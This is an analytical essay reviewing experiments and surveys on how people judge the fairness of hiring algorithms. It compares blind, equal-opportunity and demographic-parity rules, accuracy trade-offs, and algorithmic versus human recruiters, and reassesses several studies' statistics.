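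*Measuring Non-Expert Comprehension of Machine Learning Fairness Metrics* (2020) describes a better way to introduce such rules. Participants received a rule for making fair decisions in a scenario such as hiring, then answered several questions that tested whether they understood it. Their answers help researchers distinguish people who reject demographic parity from people who don't understand it.

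One result from Morse and colleagues suggests that expecting equal outcomes doesn't fully explain why people like blind algorithms. Readers of the unawareness notice were less confident than the control group that the algorithms would ensure equal outcomes (3.06 against 3.45). By a rough calculation, chance would produce a gap that large about once in 40 tries. These readers seem to have understood that a blind algorithm may select groups at different rates, yet they still gave it the highest fairness ratings.

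### Did women drive the result?

Northeastern University's *Job applicants perceive AI-powered hiring process as more fair*, a summary of the experiment, quotes Bart saying that women and non-binary people drove most of the effect. In the paper, unawareness raised their procedural fairness ratings by 0.23 on a standardised scale, compared with 0.09 for men, and only the increase for women and non-binary people was statistically significant.

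The researchers don't report a test of the difference between men and other participants, though. A rough test based on the sample sizes and the published regressions suggests that a gap this large would occur by chance about one time in ten. The evidence for the corresponding difference in distributive fairness is a little stronger.

The unawareness notice did not significantly increase willingness to apply, although the summary also says that people were more motivated to apply to companies with blind algorithms. Willingness averaged 2.97 out of 5 after this notice and 2.86 after the control notice (p = 0.075). The notice also had no significant effect on how attractive or trustworthy the company seemed. The researchers argue for an indirect effect, because the notice raised fairness ratings and people who gave higher fairness ratings were more willing to apply. But they randomised only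 the notice, so people who liked the sound of the company for other reasons might have both rated it as fairer and been more willing to apply.

### Equal treatment or blindness?

In the pool of 200 applicants, Lima and colleagues' description of a fair algorithm fits the equal-opportunity split but rules out demographic parity, under which qualified people in Dana's group do better than those in Paul's. Whether the unaware algorithm fits depends on whether attending a favoured college counts as a qualification, which the description doesn't specify.

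The rule closest to what people want is probably conditional demographic parity, which requires equal selection rates for both groups within each category of applicant, such as each level of qualification. In *Human, Algorithm, or Both?* (2026), Kaya and Bogers interviewed jobseekers, recruiters and company representatives about fairness in algorithmic hiring, and identified this rule as one that fits what the interviewees said. The interviews and ratings both point to a similar rule.

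Lima and colleagues don't say whether their fair algorithm sees applicants' groups. Some participants may have assumed it doesn't, since that is the obvious way to treat people the same "regardless of their demographic group". Morse and colleagues' unawareness notice describes an algorithm that doesn't see groups and adds that applicants are therefore treated equally. The best-rated description in each experiment thus combines equal treatment with stated or implied blindness to groups, so we can't tell from the ratings which of the two people valued. An experiment could separate them by describing one algorithm that uses group membership to give qualified people equal chances, and another that ignores it and gives them unequal chances.

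People acting as employers also seem to think more often about equal treatment than equal numbers. *Does Fair Ranking Improve Minority Outcomes?* (2020) describes an online hiring experiment in which participants could comment on their choices. In these comments, 12.4% said they had tried to select men and women equally, while 35% preferred to treat similar candidates alike regardless of gender. A few had passed over one group for one job and tried to make up for it in the next.

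*Mathematical Notions vs. Human Perception of Fairness* (Srivastava, Heidari and Krause, 2019) found instead that demographic parity best matched participants' choices between algorithms. The setting may explain part of the difference, since the scenarios included predicting crime. What participants saw probably matters too. One remarked that the algorithms "think very poorly of white men and black women", so they were evidently looking at how each group fared, and unequal results are easy to notice when they are shown. A jobseeker reading a company notice sees only a promise such as "we don't look at your race", which is easy to understand.

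### How much accuracy will people give up?

Demographic parity can reduce accuracy. Suppose the company with 200 applicants now has 100 interviews to offer, enough for all 60 qualified people in Paul's group and all 40 in Dana's. Interviewing those 100 people satisfies equal opportunity with no mistakes. Demographic parity requires 50 from each group, so 10 unqualified people from Dana's group get interviews and 10 qualified people from Paul's do not.

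Vancompernolle Vromman, Hericher and colleagues (2026), in *Is It Fair to be Accurate?*, asked how people judge a company that has to choose between accuracy and equal chances for men and women. In three experiments, UK residents recruited through Prolific read about a company called FloCos that was choosing between two settings for its AI. Option A was more accurate but gave men better chances than equally skilled women, while Option B was less accurate but gave equally skilled men and women the same chances. After reading about both, half the participants learned that FloCos had chosen A and half that it had chosen B.

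The first experiment was about hiring and the second was about dismissing employees. The third was about hiring again, but gave figures for accuracy. With option A, all 100 people hired have the required skills. With option B, some participants read that 90 do, and others read that 60 do.

Participants rated how much the choice made them feel condemning emotions, such as anger and disgust, and praising emotions, such as gratitude and inspiration. Both scales ran from 1 (not at all) to 7.

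| Experiment | Participants | Condemning emotions (A / B) | Praising emotions (A / B) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hiring | 113 | 2.58 / 1.74 | 1.73 / 2.32 |
| Dismissal | 110 | 2.87 / 2.16 | 1.57 / 2.40 |
| Hiring, B 90% accurate | 261 in both versions | 2.27 / 1.43 | 1.74 / 2.73 |
| Hiring, B 60% accurate | | 2.33 / 1.75 | 1.83 / 2.23* |

*Not significant (p = 0.07).*

Participants condemned the biased option more and praised the unbiased option more every time. Their reactions were mild on average, with every mean below 3 on a scale that goes up to 7. The choice also affected what participants said they would tell others. In the first experiment, those who read about a company that chose the biased option said they were more inclined to speak badly of the company, by about one point on a 7-point scale.

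Vancompernolle Vromman and colleagues conclude that people approve of a fair algorithm only if the loss of accuracy is tolerable. When the fair algorithm was 90% accurate, a company's choice to use it made people feel more praising emotions, which predicted that they would speak well of the company. At 60% accuracy, this indirect effect was smaller and no longer significant.

An appendix to the paper gives reason to doubt that approval faded. Choosing option B raised positive word of mouth by a total of 0.60 points at 90% accuracy and 0.53 points at 60%, including effects that didn't come through praising emotions. It barely declined even though 40 of every 100 new employees now lacked the skills for the job. The effect of the biased choice on negative word of mouth was, if anything, larger in the 60% version (0.94 points against 0.59). Praising emotions seemed to weaken, but the paper doesn't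 report a test of the change, and a rough calculation suggests it could arise by chance about once in 12 tries.

The experiments may also overstate how much this sort of fairness reduces accuracy. Option B's promise of equal chances at equal skills is close to equal opportunity, and the company with 100 interviews could keep that promise without interviewing anyone unqualified. Real scores are imperfect, so equal opportunity usually lowers accuracy somewhat, but a drop from 100% to 60% looks extreme. The accuracy figure also counts only how many of the people hired have the skills, and ignores the skilled people who were turned away. The unaware algorithm that gave Dana's group 10 of 50 interviews was 100% accurate by that measure, although it passed over 30 of the group's 40 qualified applicants.

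In other research, people were more sensitive to accuracy. *Public perception of accuracy-fairness trade-offs in algorithmic decisions in the United States* (Mourali, Novakowski and colleagues, 2025) compared "equal treatment" algorithms, which leave out protected characteristics and are more accurate, with "equal impact" algorithms, which narrow the gaps between groups. Support for equal-impact algorithms dropped sharply as their accuracy fell further behind. People cared more about equal impact when the equal-treatment algorithm produced very unequal outcomes. Democrats tended to put equal impact ahead of accuracy, while Republicans tended to do the reverse. Srivastava and colleagues found that people gave accuracy more weight than equality when the stakes were high, as in predictions that could change a defendant's life.

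Much of this difference is probably due to the alternatives people were offered. The accurate algorithm at FloCos openly favours men, and many people will accept a less accurate system to avoid a sexist one. Mourali and colleagues' accurate algorithm applies the same rule to everyone, so people who value equal treatment can choose it without going against that value.

### Would people let an algorithm use race or gender?

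The best evidence comes from a survey about bail decisions. Nyarko and colleagues asked a representative sample of 1,009 US adults to choose between a tool that ignores a defendant's race and one that takes it into account. Others answered the same question about gender. Among people who received no further information, 90% of those asked about race preferred the race-blind tool, and 76% strongly preferred it, while 65% of those asked about gender preferred the gender-blind tool.

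Some participants first read a short argument against tools that are blind to race or gender. The argument about race was that police often arrest Black men for minor violations but let white men go for the same ones. Three earlier arrests are therefore weaker evidence that a defendant is dangerous if he is Black than if he is white, and a race-blind tool will overestimate the risk Black defendants pose. The argument about gender was that women are less likely than men to commit violent crimes, so a gender-blind tool will overestimate the risk women pose.

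After reading this, people on average no longer had a clear preference, with answers close to zero on a scale from -3 (strongly prefer the blind tool) to 3 (strongly prefer the other tool). Separate samples of 209 computer scientists and 249 practising lawyers shifted by similar amounts. The lawyers' shift is surprising because their profession firmly defends blindness.

Another part of the experiment supports Nyarko and colleagues' view that many people value blindness as a means of protecting disadvantaged groups. Some participants read how many Black and white defendants each tool would release. Support for the race-aware tool rose with the share of Black defendants it released. Participants who read that it would release fewer answered almost exactly like those who had read nothing, as if the latter had already assumed it would release fewer.

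Asked to explain their choice in their own words, most people called the use of race wrong or biased, and hardly anyone mentioned results. When the researchers offered two reasons to choose from, about a quarter of those given no extra information chose protecting Black or female defendants over treating people as individuals. This group changed its mind most after reading the argument, but the rest, who said they objected on principle, also changed their views somewhat.

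An average near zero means that people were divided or unsure, not that they approved, and they had read only one side of the argument. That argument also combined two points, that using race would help Black defendants and that it would correct a mistake. Many of those who changed their minds in favour of the race-aware tool said that it would predict better. The versions with release figures left out the point about mistakes, and none of them got as much support as the general argument, even when the tool released 70% of Black defendants.

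An older survey that Nyarko and colleagues describe also suggests that people are more willing to accept the use of race or gender if it improves accuracy. Of 100 workers on Mechanical Turk, 21% thought it fair for a bail tool to use race, and 42% did if race made the predictions more accurate. The figures for gender were 26% and 55%. A later survey found that people generally preferred a blind tool to one that used race to equalise accuracy or release rates, but were split when the aim was to equalise false alarms, where the tool wrongly labels someone dangerous.

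This matters for hiring because an algorithm can use group membership for different purposes. The correction in Ho and Xiang's example of computer science electives rests on the same kind of argument as the one about arrests, so it might persuade people in the same way, but bonus points for Dana might not. Even corrections may well get less support in hiring, because applicants compete for interviews. Nobody seems to have repeated the experiment with a hiring algorithm.

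### Should employers build what people prefer?

Bart advises companies to consider the unawareness approach and to tell applicants about it, because people act on what they believe about a hiring process. An algorithm that is fair by some statistical standard can still damage a company's reputation and put off good candidates if they think it is unfair. There is also a democratic argument for considering public attitudes. Lima and colleagues write that studying public perceptions helps keep the development and regulation of algorithms in line with what people expect. Applicants have to live with the decisions, so it would be odd for engineers to choose among 20 definitions of fairness without asking them.

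One objection to the preferred rule is that it may do little about unequal results. The company that gave Paul's group 40 interviews and Dana's group 10 could truthfully publish Morse and colleagues' sentence about not considering protected characteristics. Applicants would probably think better of the company, but Dana's chances would not improve. The company's practice would also match its explanation, as Bart says it should.

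It is unclear whether the public, all things considered, wants algorithms that ignore traits such as race and gender. In a national survey by the Leadership Conference, a US civil rights organisation, 75% of adults supported making companies prove that the AI they use for decisions about jobs, loans and housing does not discriminate by race, gender or disability, and 66% supported testing for racial and gender bias before use. The organisation campaigns on the issue, and questions like these are easy to agree with. Many of the same people presumably also like the idea of an algorithm that ignores race, but a company can't test for racial bias without knowing, or at least estimating, the race of the people in its data.

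An employer can partly meet both demands by using group data only to test its algorithm. If the company ran a test on past applicants, it would find that the algorithm picks four people from Paul's group for every one from Dana's, and that college is the reason. It could then drop college and get close to the 30 / 20 split, still without using applicants' groups to score them.

Nyarko and colleagues propose that officials build two versions of a bail tool, one with the protected characteristic and one without, and adopt whichever is better for the disadvantaged group. They warn that the legality of this test is uncertain because of *Ricci v. DeStefano* (2009). In that case the city of New Haven threw out a promotion exam for firefighters after no Black candidate scored high enough, and the Supreme Court ruled for the firefighters who would have been promoted. Nyarko and colleagues suggest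 that testing on old records, before anyone has a result that could be taken away, would be easier to defend. They also note that *Ricci* was decided under employment law, which may not carry over to courts but does apply to employers.

Testing also can't ensure that a blind and accurate algorithm selects equal numbers from each group, whichever features it uses. If 60 people in one group and 40 in the other are qualified, such an algorithm will tend to fill 50 places with about 30 people from the first group and 20 from the second. To select 25 from each, the company would have to consider group membership, and it could no longer tell applicants that it ignores it.

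## How is a hiring algorithm judged beside a human recruiter?

People tend to consider the same rejection less fair when it comes from an algorithm than from a recruiter, yet many also think algorithms are less biased. Which belief matters more seems to depend on the recruiter they have in mind, their own experience of discrimination and what they know about the people the algorithm selects. Lima and colleagues asked only about algorithms, so participants' ratings don't show whether they would have preferred a person.

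### What people say when they know little about the algorithm

On 30 July 2026, YouGov (2026) asked 4,926 adults in Great Britain whether it is acceptable or unacceptable for employers to use AI "to help narrow down job applicants for roles". According to TechRadar's *Workers are hitting back at employer plans to use AI*, 64% said it was unacceptable. Among people in middle-class households, 30% found it acceptable, compared with 20% in working-class households.

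Pew Research Center's *AI in Hiring and Evaluating Workers* (2023) reports that about two-thirds of US adults would not want to apply for a job where AI helps make hiring decisions. TechRepublic's *66% of Americans Would Not Want AI to Help Make Hiring Decisions* quotes a woman in her 40s who worried that she might be "dismissed outright" for not having the "right" keywords on her application.

Opposition depends on how much the AI decides. Tech Brew (2023) reports that in the same survey, 71% opposed AI making the final hiring choice and only 7% favoured it. For AI reviewing applications, 41% were opposed, 28% were in favour and 30% were unsure. The algorithm in Lima and colleagues' hiring experiment only recommends people for interview, so it is closer to reviewing applications than to making the final choice.

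The answer options matter too. In YouGov's *Regulation of Artificial Intelligence (AI)*, a US poll, 11% said that using AI to evaluate job applications is always morally acceptable, 41% said sometimes and 35% said never, so about half could accept it in some circumstances. The British question had no "sometimes" option, so people who would let AI discard incomplete applications but not rank candidates had to choose a side. The polls also covered different countries, which may explain part of the difference.

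### The same rejection from a person and from an algorithm

To separate dislike of algorithms from dislike of the way companies hire, researchers need to describe the same decision twice and change only who made it, which a poll about AI doesn't do. Treyger, Taylor and colleagues (2023) did this in *Assessing and Suing an Algorithm*, a study for RAND, a US research organisation, with a representative sample of 5,000 people. All of them read about a very well-qualified jobseeker who submits a résumé, completes a video interview and doesn't get the job. In one version, human-resources professionals assess the applicants, and in the other an AI algorithm does.

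Of those who read about the algorithm, 65.3% called the process unfair. Of those who read about the human professionals, 23.4% did.

Participants then read about an unemployed person who applied for benefits and was entitled to them, but didn't get them because either officials or an algorithm suspected fraud. This time 70% called the algorithm's process unfair and 41.5% the officials'. Some people had now read about two algorithms, which made them more critical. Among those reading about an algorithm for the first time, the figure was 65.4%, almost exactly the same as for hiring, although the decision on benefits was plainly a mistake and the hiring decision might not have been. The corresponding figures for human decision-makers were 23.4% for hiring and 40.5% for benefits. People seem to have judged humans partly by whether they got the decision wrong, and to have objected to the algorithm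 either way. (The stories differ in other respects, so this is only suggestive.)

Treyger and colleagues also asked what might be wrong with the hiring process.

| Share who agreed that the process… | Algorithm | Human professionals |
|---|---|---|
| may not identify the best candidates | 79.8% | 59.8% |
| is not transparent | 60.0% | 50.9% |
| may be biased against certain groups | 55.3% | 52.5% |

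The main worry about the algorithm is that it will pick the wrong people. Suspicion of bias was nearly the same for the algorithm and the human recruiter. The researchers report this small difference as significant at p < 0.00001, but a standard test on these sample sizes gives a p-value of about 0.05.

When asked about decisions in general, most respondents thought that AI was less biased than humans but that humans were more accurate. Among those with an opinion, 60% of non-Hispanic white respondents and 56% of other respondents chose AI as less biased, while 22% and 24% chose humans. On accuracy, 68% and 64% chose humans.

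The video interview may have made the algorithm look worse. Treyger and colleagues cite a 2018 Pew survey in which 57% of people considered automated résumé screening unfair and 66% considered automated video analysis unfair. The gap between the algorithm and the human recruiter might be smaller in an experiment about résumés alone.

### What do applicants think an algorithm will miss?

Lee found in *Understanding perception of algorithmic decisions* (2018) that how fair people think an algorithm is depends on the task. People rated managers and algorithms about equally fair at assigning and scheduling work, but thought algorithms less fair than managers at hiring and evaluating employees, which they saw as tasks that need human judgement.

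Lavanchy, Reichert and colleagues ran four studies on Amazon Mechanical Turk for *Applicants’ Fairness Perceptions of Algorithm-driven Hiring Procedures*. In the first, 249 people imagined applying for a job that matched their profile and rated the fairness of the recruitment process from 0 to 10. The average was 7.95 when the hiring manager screened résumés, 4.97 when the manager had an algorithm's help and 3.79 when the algorithm screened them alone.

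The gap between the manager and the algorithm is about 1.8 standard deviations, compared with a fairness gap of 1.3 between the fair and discriminatory algorithms in Lima and colleagues' hiring experiment. The samples and scales differ, so the comparison is loose, but it suggests that whether a manager or an algorithm does the screening may matter to people at least as much as which group an algorithm favours. The description probably adds to the effect, since it stresses that the algorithm selects people without intervention from the hiring manager.

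Keeping the manager involved closed only 28% of the gap, which is a problem for employers who hope that having a human in the final step will resolve people's objections. Participants also disagreed much more about the two processes with an algorithm (standard deviations of 3.01 and 2.77) than about the manager alone (1.85), so some evidently didn't mind the algorithm.

People's dislike of hiring algorithms does not seem to come only from expecting to lose. In the second study, 272 people first learned whether they had made the shortlist and then who had decided. Those on the shortlist rated the process at 7.30 if a person had chosen them and 5.11 if an algorithm had. Ratings did not differ significantly between people rejected by a human and people shortlisted by an algorithm. Rejection may have widened the gap between human and algorithm, but the evidence for that is weak (p = 0.095).

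In their remaining studies, Lavanchy and colleagues found support for a different explanation, that applicants expect an algorithm to overlook what is unusual about them. For example, a program that searches for keywords might reject a statistician who uses the term "numeric modeler". This explanation also fits the RAND results, in which the largest difference was about finding the best candidates. Modern screening software can do much more than match keywords, but Lavanchy and colleagues suspect that applicants still have the older programs in mind.

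### When the rejection comes with a reason

If people think an algorithm has judged them on the wrong things, telling them what it looked at should help. Malin, Fleiß and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Rejected by an AI?* with 921 working-age people in Austria, adapting an older study of rejection letters. Participants imagined applying for a job as a senior marketing manager, going through an unpleasant process with questions that felt too personal, and receiving a rejection email. In half of the versions, a human recruiter interviewed them and chose the candidates for the next round, and in the other half, an AI conversational agent did. Half of the emails explained the rejection by saying that the successful candidates had at least 15 years of relevant experience, as well as experience in senior management and the industry.

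| Average rating, five-point scales | AI, no reason | AI, reason | Human, no reason | Human, reason |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fairness of the outcome | 1.86 | 2.18 | 2.18 | 2.23 |
| Fairness of the process | 1.70 | 2.10 | 2.12 | 2.32 |
| Interpersonal treatment | 1.69 | 2.21 | 2.06 | 2.26 |
| Would recommend the company | 1.49 | 1.86 | 1.75 | 1.94 |

When no reason was given, the human recruiter scored between 0.26 and 0.42 points higher than the AI. When a reason was given, the gap was below 0.1 on every measure except process fairness, where it was 0.20 to 0.25 and probably not due to chance. Giving a reason raised the AI's scores significantly more than the human's on outcome fairness and interpersonal treatment, although the researchers had expected the opposite.

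Malin and colleagues also compare an AI that gives a reason with a recruiter who doesn't. They conclude that people still find the recruiter's process fairer but feel that the AI treats them better. The tables don't really support either claim, because the difference in process fairness is 0.02 points and the difference in interpersonal treatment (0.15 points) could also be due to chance. People seem to rate the two about the same.

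Even when participants were given no reason, the penalty for using AI in this experiment was at most half a standard deviation, much smaller than in Lavanchy and colleagues' first study. One likely cause is that Lavanchy and colleagues' participants knew nothing bad about the hiring manager, whereas the recruiter in the Austrian experiment had put participants through an unpleasant interview. The samples and questions also differ, and earlier results on the fairness of the process are mixed. Malin and colleagues cite several studies that found no difference between AI and human recruiters, and others in which applicants thought AI evaluated interviews or résumés more fairly.

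### Why an algorithm can seem more objective

Historians of science use the term *mechanical objectivity* for the belief that machines show the world without an observer's values, interests and prejudices. People once believed this of photographs and X-rays. Amazon's résumé model shows that it is not true of algorithms. The belief is still appealing, because software that can't respond to an applicant's charm presumably can't dislike their accent either.

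The choice between an algorithm and a human recruiter should matter most to applicants who expect prejudice. *Biased Humans, (Un)Biased Algorithms?* (Pethig and Kroenung, 2022) reports three studies, with 1,107 people in the United States, that tested whether women choose an algorithm when the alternative is a man. In the first, white, unemployed job seekers chose whether an algorithm or a research assistant would estimate their chances of finding a job, with a 50-cent bonus if the estimate was better than another participant's. In the second, participants imagined applying for their dream job and chose between an algorithm and a human evaluator. In the third, they imagined seeking a new role at their own company and rated their preference from 1 (definitely the human) to 7 (definitely the algorithm).

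| Preference for the algorithm | Women, instead of a man | Women, instead of a woman | Men, instead of a woman | Men, instead of a man |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unemployed jobseekers | 66% | 39% | 71% | 60% |
| Imagined job application | 46% | 25% | 36% | 26% |
| New role, scale from 1 to 7 | 3.52 | 3.02 | 3.01 | 2.66 |

In all three studies, women were more interested in the algorithm if the human evaluator was a man, but they did not always prefer it to him. More than half of the women in the imagined job application still chose the man, and every average in the third study was below the neutral point of 4. Only the unemployed women mostly chose the algorithm over a man, and that study had just 76 women.

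The evidence for the imagined application is also weaker than its p-value of 0.004 would normally indicate. The difference among women was not significant after the planned data collection (44% against 31%), and the researchers then recruited 200 more people. They disclose this, but adding participants after an inconclusive result makes a false positive more likely.

Men's answers changed in the same direction as women's, but by smaller amounts. A rough test found no clear evidence in any of the studies that the effect is larger for women. The results might therefore reflect a general wariness of evaluators of the other sex rather than women's specific experience of having their abilities doubted.

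The third study also measured objectivity, using almost the same four statements as Lima and colleagues. Both women and men rated the algorithm as more objective than a manager of the opposite sex but less objective than one of their own sex. On a scale from 1 to 11, women rated it 0.60 points above the male manager and 0.27 below the female one, while men rated it 0.35 points above the female manager and 0.34 below the male one. Pethig and Kroenung conclude that perceived objectivity helps to explain women's preference. The evidence is borderline, because the difference in objectivity has a p-value of 0.061 and the 94% confidence interval they report for the indirect effect only just excludes zero.

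### Does experience of discrimination change the comparison?

Gender only roughly predicts what people expect from a recruiter. Koch-Bayram, Kaibel and colleagues (2023) instead asked about past experience of discrimination, in two experiments where participants went through a digital interview. Overall, having an algorithm make the decision lowered fairness ratings and made the employer less attractive, but people who had experienced discrimination viewed the algorithm more positively than people who had not. Telling participants that the algorithm was there to prevent prejudice made no detectable difference.

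Malin and colleagues counted in how many of six situations each participant had experienced discrimination, which allows a rough check of whether such experiences make people more open to algorithms in particular. If they do, they should raise ratings of the AI more than ratings of the human recruiter. For each additional situation, process fairness ratings were about 0.04 points higher for both. On the other measures, the association was sometimes stronger for the AI and sometimes for the human. However, the AI in this study had also asked intrusive questions, which may have left it with little appeal as a neutral alternative.

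The RAND experiment gives some indirect support. Using an algorithm for hiring raised the share who called the process unfair by 45 percentage points among non-Hispanic white respondents and by 37 points among everyone else. Members of minority groups thus saw less difference between the algorithm and human professionals, perhaps because they expected less of the humans. But the algorithm also slightly increased suspicion of bias, by 4.1 points among minority respondents and 2.2 points among white respondents.

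### Telling people whom the algorithm hires

All of these participants had to guess whether the algorithm would be more or less prejudiced than a recruiter. *Knowing How Personnel Selection Algorithms Compare With Human Recruiters* (Arnestad, Bigman and colleagues, 2025) reports three experiments, with 1,382 people, that tested the effect of telling people how the two compare. Participants who learned that an algorithm leads companies to hire more women or members of racial minorities than human recruiters do rated it higher on ability, benevolence and integrity. They were also more willing to adopt it and follow its recommendations. The effects reversed when participants learned that the algorithm leads companies to hire fewer women or minorities.

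The result for ability is interesting because doubts about an algorithm's ability are the main reason people give for preferring a human. News about who gets hired doesn't directly show whether those people are good at the job, but participants seem to have used it as a shortcut for judging the algorithm's ability. If recruiters have been overlooking good women, an algorithm that hires more women may be better at spotting talent.

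This seems to conflict with Lima and colleagues' hiring experiment, where a preference for marginalised groups made the algorithm seem less fair than the control version and, if anything, slightly less trustworthy. But people are likely to draw different conclusions from the two descriptions, even though both could be true of the same algorithm. Suppose a company's recruiters give 10 of 50 interviews to people from Dana's group, and an algorithm gives that group 20. Told only this, many people will probably assume that the recruiters were biased and the algorithm corrected for it. Lima and colleagues' participants instead read that the algorithm is more likely to recommend Dana than a similarly qualified Paul, which makes it much harder to see the extra interviews as a correction.

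A flawed algorithm may also look acceptable beside a worse recruiter, and Lima and colleagues gave their participants no recruiter's record for comparison. An experiment could separate these explanations by giving participants both the hiring numbers and the rule that produces them. If approval fell once people knew that the algorithm gives Dana extra points, the favourable ratings in Arnestad and colleagues' experiments would be partly due to participants not knowing the rule.

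### Does a biased algorithm get off more lightly than a biased person?

Some research suggests that people judge a hiring algorithm less harshly than a human recruiter when it discriminates. *Algorithmic Discrimination Causes Less Moral Outrage Than Human Discrimination* (2023), by Bigman and colleagues, reports eight studies of gender discrimination in hiring. People were less outraged when an algorithm discriminated than when a person did, mainly because they didn't think the algorithm had a prejudiced motive. They were also less inclined to hold the company responsible or find it legally liable. But companies also got less credit for reducing gender inequality when an algorithm did it.

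Bonezzi and Ostinelli (2021), in *Can Algorithms Legitimize Discrimination?*, found that people are less likely to see a racial or gender disparity as bias if it comes from an algorithm. They explain that people expect algorithms to apply the same rules to everybody. The same disregard for the individual bothered the applicants studied by Lavanchy and colleagues. It sounds bad to someone who hopes to stand out, but reassuring to someone who fears discrimination.

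*People Perceive Algorithmic Assessments as Less Fair and Trustworthy* (Mok, Nanda and Anderson, 2023) reports the opposite, though its experiment was about loans rather than hiring. The 179 participants saw ten loan applicants, one at a time, with a prediction of whether each would repay, and then learned whether the applicant had. The predictions came from a "credit analyst" for some participants and a "statistical model" for others. In every version, four of the ten predictions were wrong, each marking someone who repaid as a bad risk. These mistakes affected two men and two women in the unbiased version, and four women in the biased version, where every woman who repaid had been marked as a bad risk.

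Participants rated the model as less accurate, fair and understandable than the analyst, although the two made identical predictions. The gap tended to be wider when the mistakes all affected women, and participants rated a biased analyst about the same as an unbiased model. Participants could see how often the model and the analyst were right, so an assumption that the model would perform worse can't fully explain its lower ratings.

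However, women made up 57% of the people who judged the model but only 35% of those who judged the analyst, a difference that would rarely arise by chance. If women were harsher than men were on a predictor that was biased against women, this imbalance would exaggerate the penalty for a biased algorithm.

Even so, the results don't contradict each other as much as they seem to. Outrage is partly a judgement about motives, so it makes sense to be less angry at software than at a sexist manager, even for someone who rates the software's decisions as less fair. The type of evidence also differs. A gap between men and women in hiring could have an innocent explanation, and people may be readier to believe in one if a rule-following machine produced the gap. Mok and colleagues' participants had no such room for doubt, because they saw that the women the model had marked as bad risks had repaid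 their loans. People may therefore give an algorithm the benefit of the doubt on bias until its mistakes are obvious.

In the RAND data, about 41% of people who read about an algorithm making the hiring decision thought the process both unfair and possibly biased, compared with 17% of those who read about human professionals. Among only those who called the process unfair, fewer suspected bias when an algorithm had made the decision (63%) than when human professionals had (73%). This doesn't necessarily show leniency toward algorithms, because few people called the human process unfair, and those who did may have been especially alert to prejudice.

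Participants in Treyger and colleagues' RAND experiment were, if anything, slightly *more* likely to take legal action over an algorithm's decision than over a human one. They imagined that the decision had happened to them, and were not told it was discriminatory. Bigman and colleagues' participants were less likely to find a company liable when an algorithm made the decision, but they were judging cases of discrimination against other people.

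### How can all of these findings be true?

Most of the results make sense if applicants weigh two risks, that the evaluator will fail to see how good they are and that the evaluator will hold their group against them. For example, Dana, who would do the job well, might think a recruiter has an 80% chance of recognising this and an algorithm a 65% chance. She might also think the recruiter has a 10% chance of rejecting her because of her group, and the algorithm a 5% chance.

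- With the recruiter, her chance of getting through is 0.80 × 0.90, or 72%.
- With the algorithm, it is 0.65 × 0.95, or about 62%.

Dana thinks the algorithm is less biased but still prefers the recruiter, like the RAND respondents who thought AI was less biased and humans were more accurate. If she learns something about the recruiter that raises the risk of prejudice to 30%, her chance with him falls to 56% and the algorithm gives her the better chance. Paul, who expects no prejudice from either, has no reason to switch. Pethig and Kroenung predicted that women would shift as Dana does. They made no prediction for men, who also became somewhat more interested in the algorithm when the human evaluator was a woman.

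Information about results can change either number. Learning that the algorithm hires more women than recruiters do might persuade Dana that it is less prejudiced and recognises ability more often. This fits the higher ratings in Arnestad and colleagues' experiments. A rejection that cites the other candidates' 15 years of experience also reassures her that the algorithm used relevant information.

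Self-interest can't fully explain the objection to algorithms, though. Shortlisted participants in Lavanchy and colleagues' study had got what they wanted and still thought the algorithm less fair, and the people judging loan predictions had no loan at stake. Many people apparently think an applicant is owed a human's attention, whatever the result. If so, better software will only partly remove the objection, and an employer would do more to address it by letting a recruiter read the applications properly than by advertising a more accurate algorithm.

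None of these experiments measured how people would judge a human recruiter who favours marginalised groups, so we can't tell how much of the affirmative algorithm's low fairness rating is due to its being an algorithm. People might judge a recruiter less harshly, because a recruiter could weigh each applicant's circumstances, which might make the preference look more like judgement and less like a formula. Or they might judge a recruiter more harshly, because people attribute motives to a recruiter more readily than to software. Those who object to the preference might be angrier with somebody who chose to pass over Paul than with a program that did it automatically.

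## Do people judge differently when they have something at stake?

People rate an algorithm as fairer when it decides in their favour. Their behaviour also differs from their stated opinions. AI evaluation deters far fewer applicants in experiments than polls suggest, and the algorithm that attracts the most women is not the one people call fairest.

### Observers, imagined applicants and people with a stake

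Lima and colleagues' participants judged Dana and Paul as observers, with nothing to gain from either getting the interview. In experiments by Morse and colleagues and by Lavanchy and colleagues, participants imagined that they were the applicants, so their answers depended on how well people can predict their own reactions. Someone whose pay or job depends on the decision doesn't have to predict their reaction, and also finds out how the algorithm judged them.

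An observer who finds the affirmative algorithm somewhat unfair may be balancing Dana's interests against Paul's. If Dana and Paul rated it themselves after hearing the result, their ratings might be much further apart, and the average could depend on how many winners and losers the researchers asked.

When people have a real stake, researchers can also measure behaviour, such as whether people apply or how much pay they want. Someone who refuses to take part in a hiring process can lose the chance of a job, whereas calling it unfair has no such consequence. The unemployed jobseekers in Pethig and Kroenung's study had a very small stake, as they could win 50 cents.

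### Does a good result outweigh bias against groups?

*Factors Influencing Perceived Fairness in Algorithmic Decision-Making* (Wang, Harper and Zhu, 2020) reports an early test of whether people care more about their own result or about bias against groups. The researchers told 579 Amazon Mechanical Turk workers that the site was trying out an algorithm to award its "Master" qualification, which gives workers access to better-paid tasks. Each participant submitted a worker ID, supposedly so that the algorithm could check their record, but the algorithm didn't exist and the researchers randomly told participants that they had passed or failed.

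Before the result, participants saw a table of the algorithm's error rates. In the biased version, the algorithm made errors for 2.6% of men and 10.7% of women, and for 0.7% of white workers and about 6% of Asian, Hispanic and Native American workers. In the unbiased version, every group's rate was a little over 6%. Participants then rated the algorithm's fairness by scoring six statements from 1 to 7.

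Failing lowered the average rating by 1.03 points (95% confidence interval 0.82 to 1.25), and the biased error rates lowered it by 0.40 points (0.18 to 0.62). Wang and colleagues conclude that people may not see an algorithm as fair even if it meets a statistical fairness standard.

The bias in this experiment was fairly easy to overlook, so the result doesn't show that self-interest outweighs bias in general. Participants had to interpret a table of percentages, and a high error rate doesn't necessarily mean that a group loses out, because wrongly awarding a qualification is also an error. In a study by Lima and colleagues, stating outright that a hiring algorithm preferred privileged groups lowered its fairness rating by more than failing did here, on a scale of the same length.

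Failing can also be evidence about the algorithm, since a worker with a good record who fails has some reason to think it is inaccurate. About three-quarters of participants had expected to pass, and two of the six statements they rated were about accuracy (whether the process would lead to great hiring decisions and whether it would make mistakes). But failing also lowered the ratings of people who had expected to fail (p = 0.02). The result was no surprise to them, so self-interest or disappointment probably played a part.

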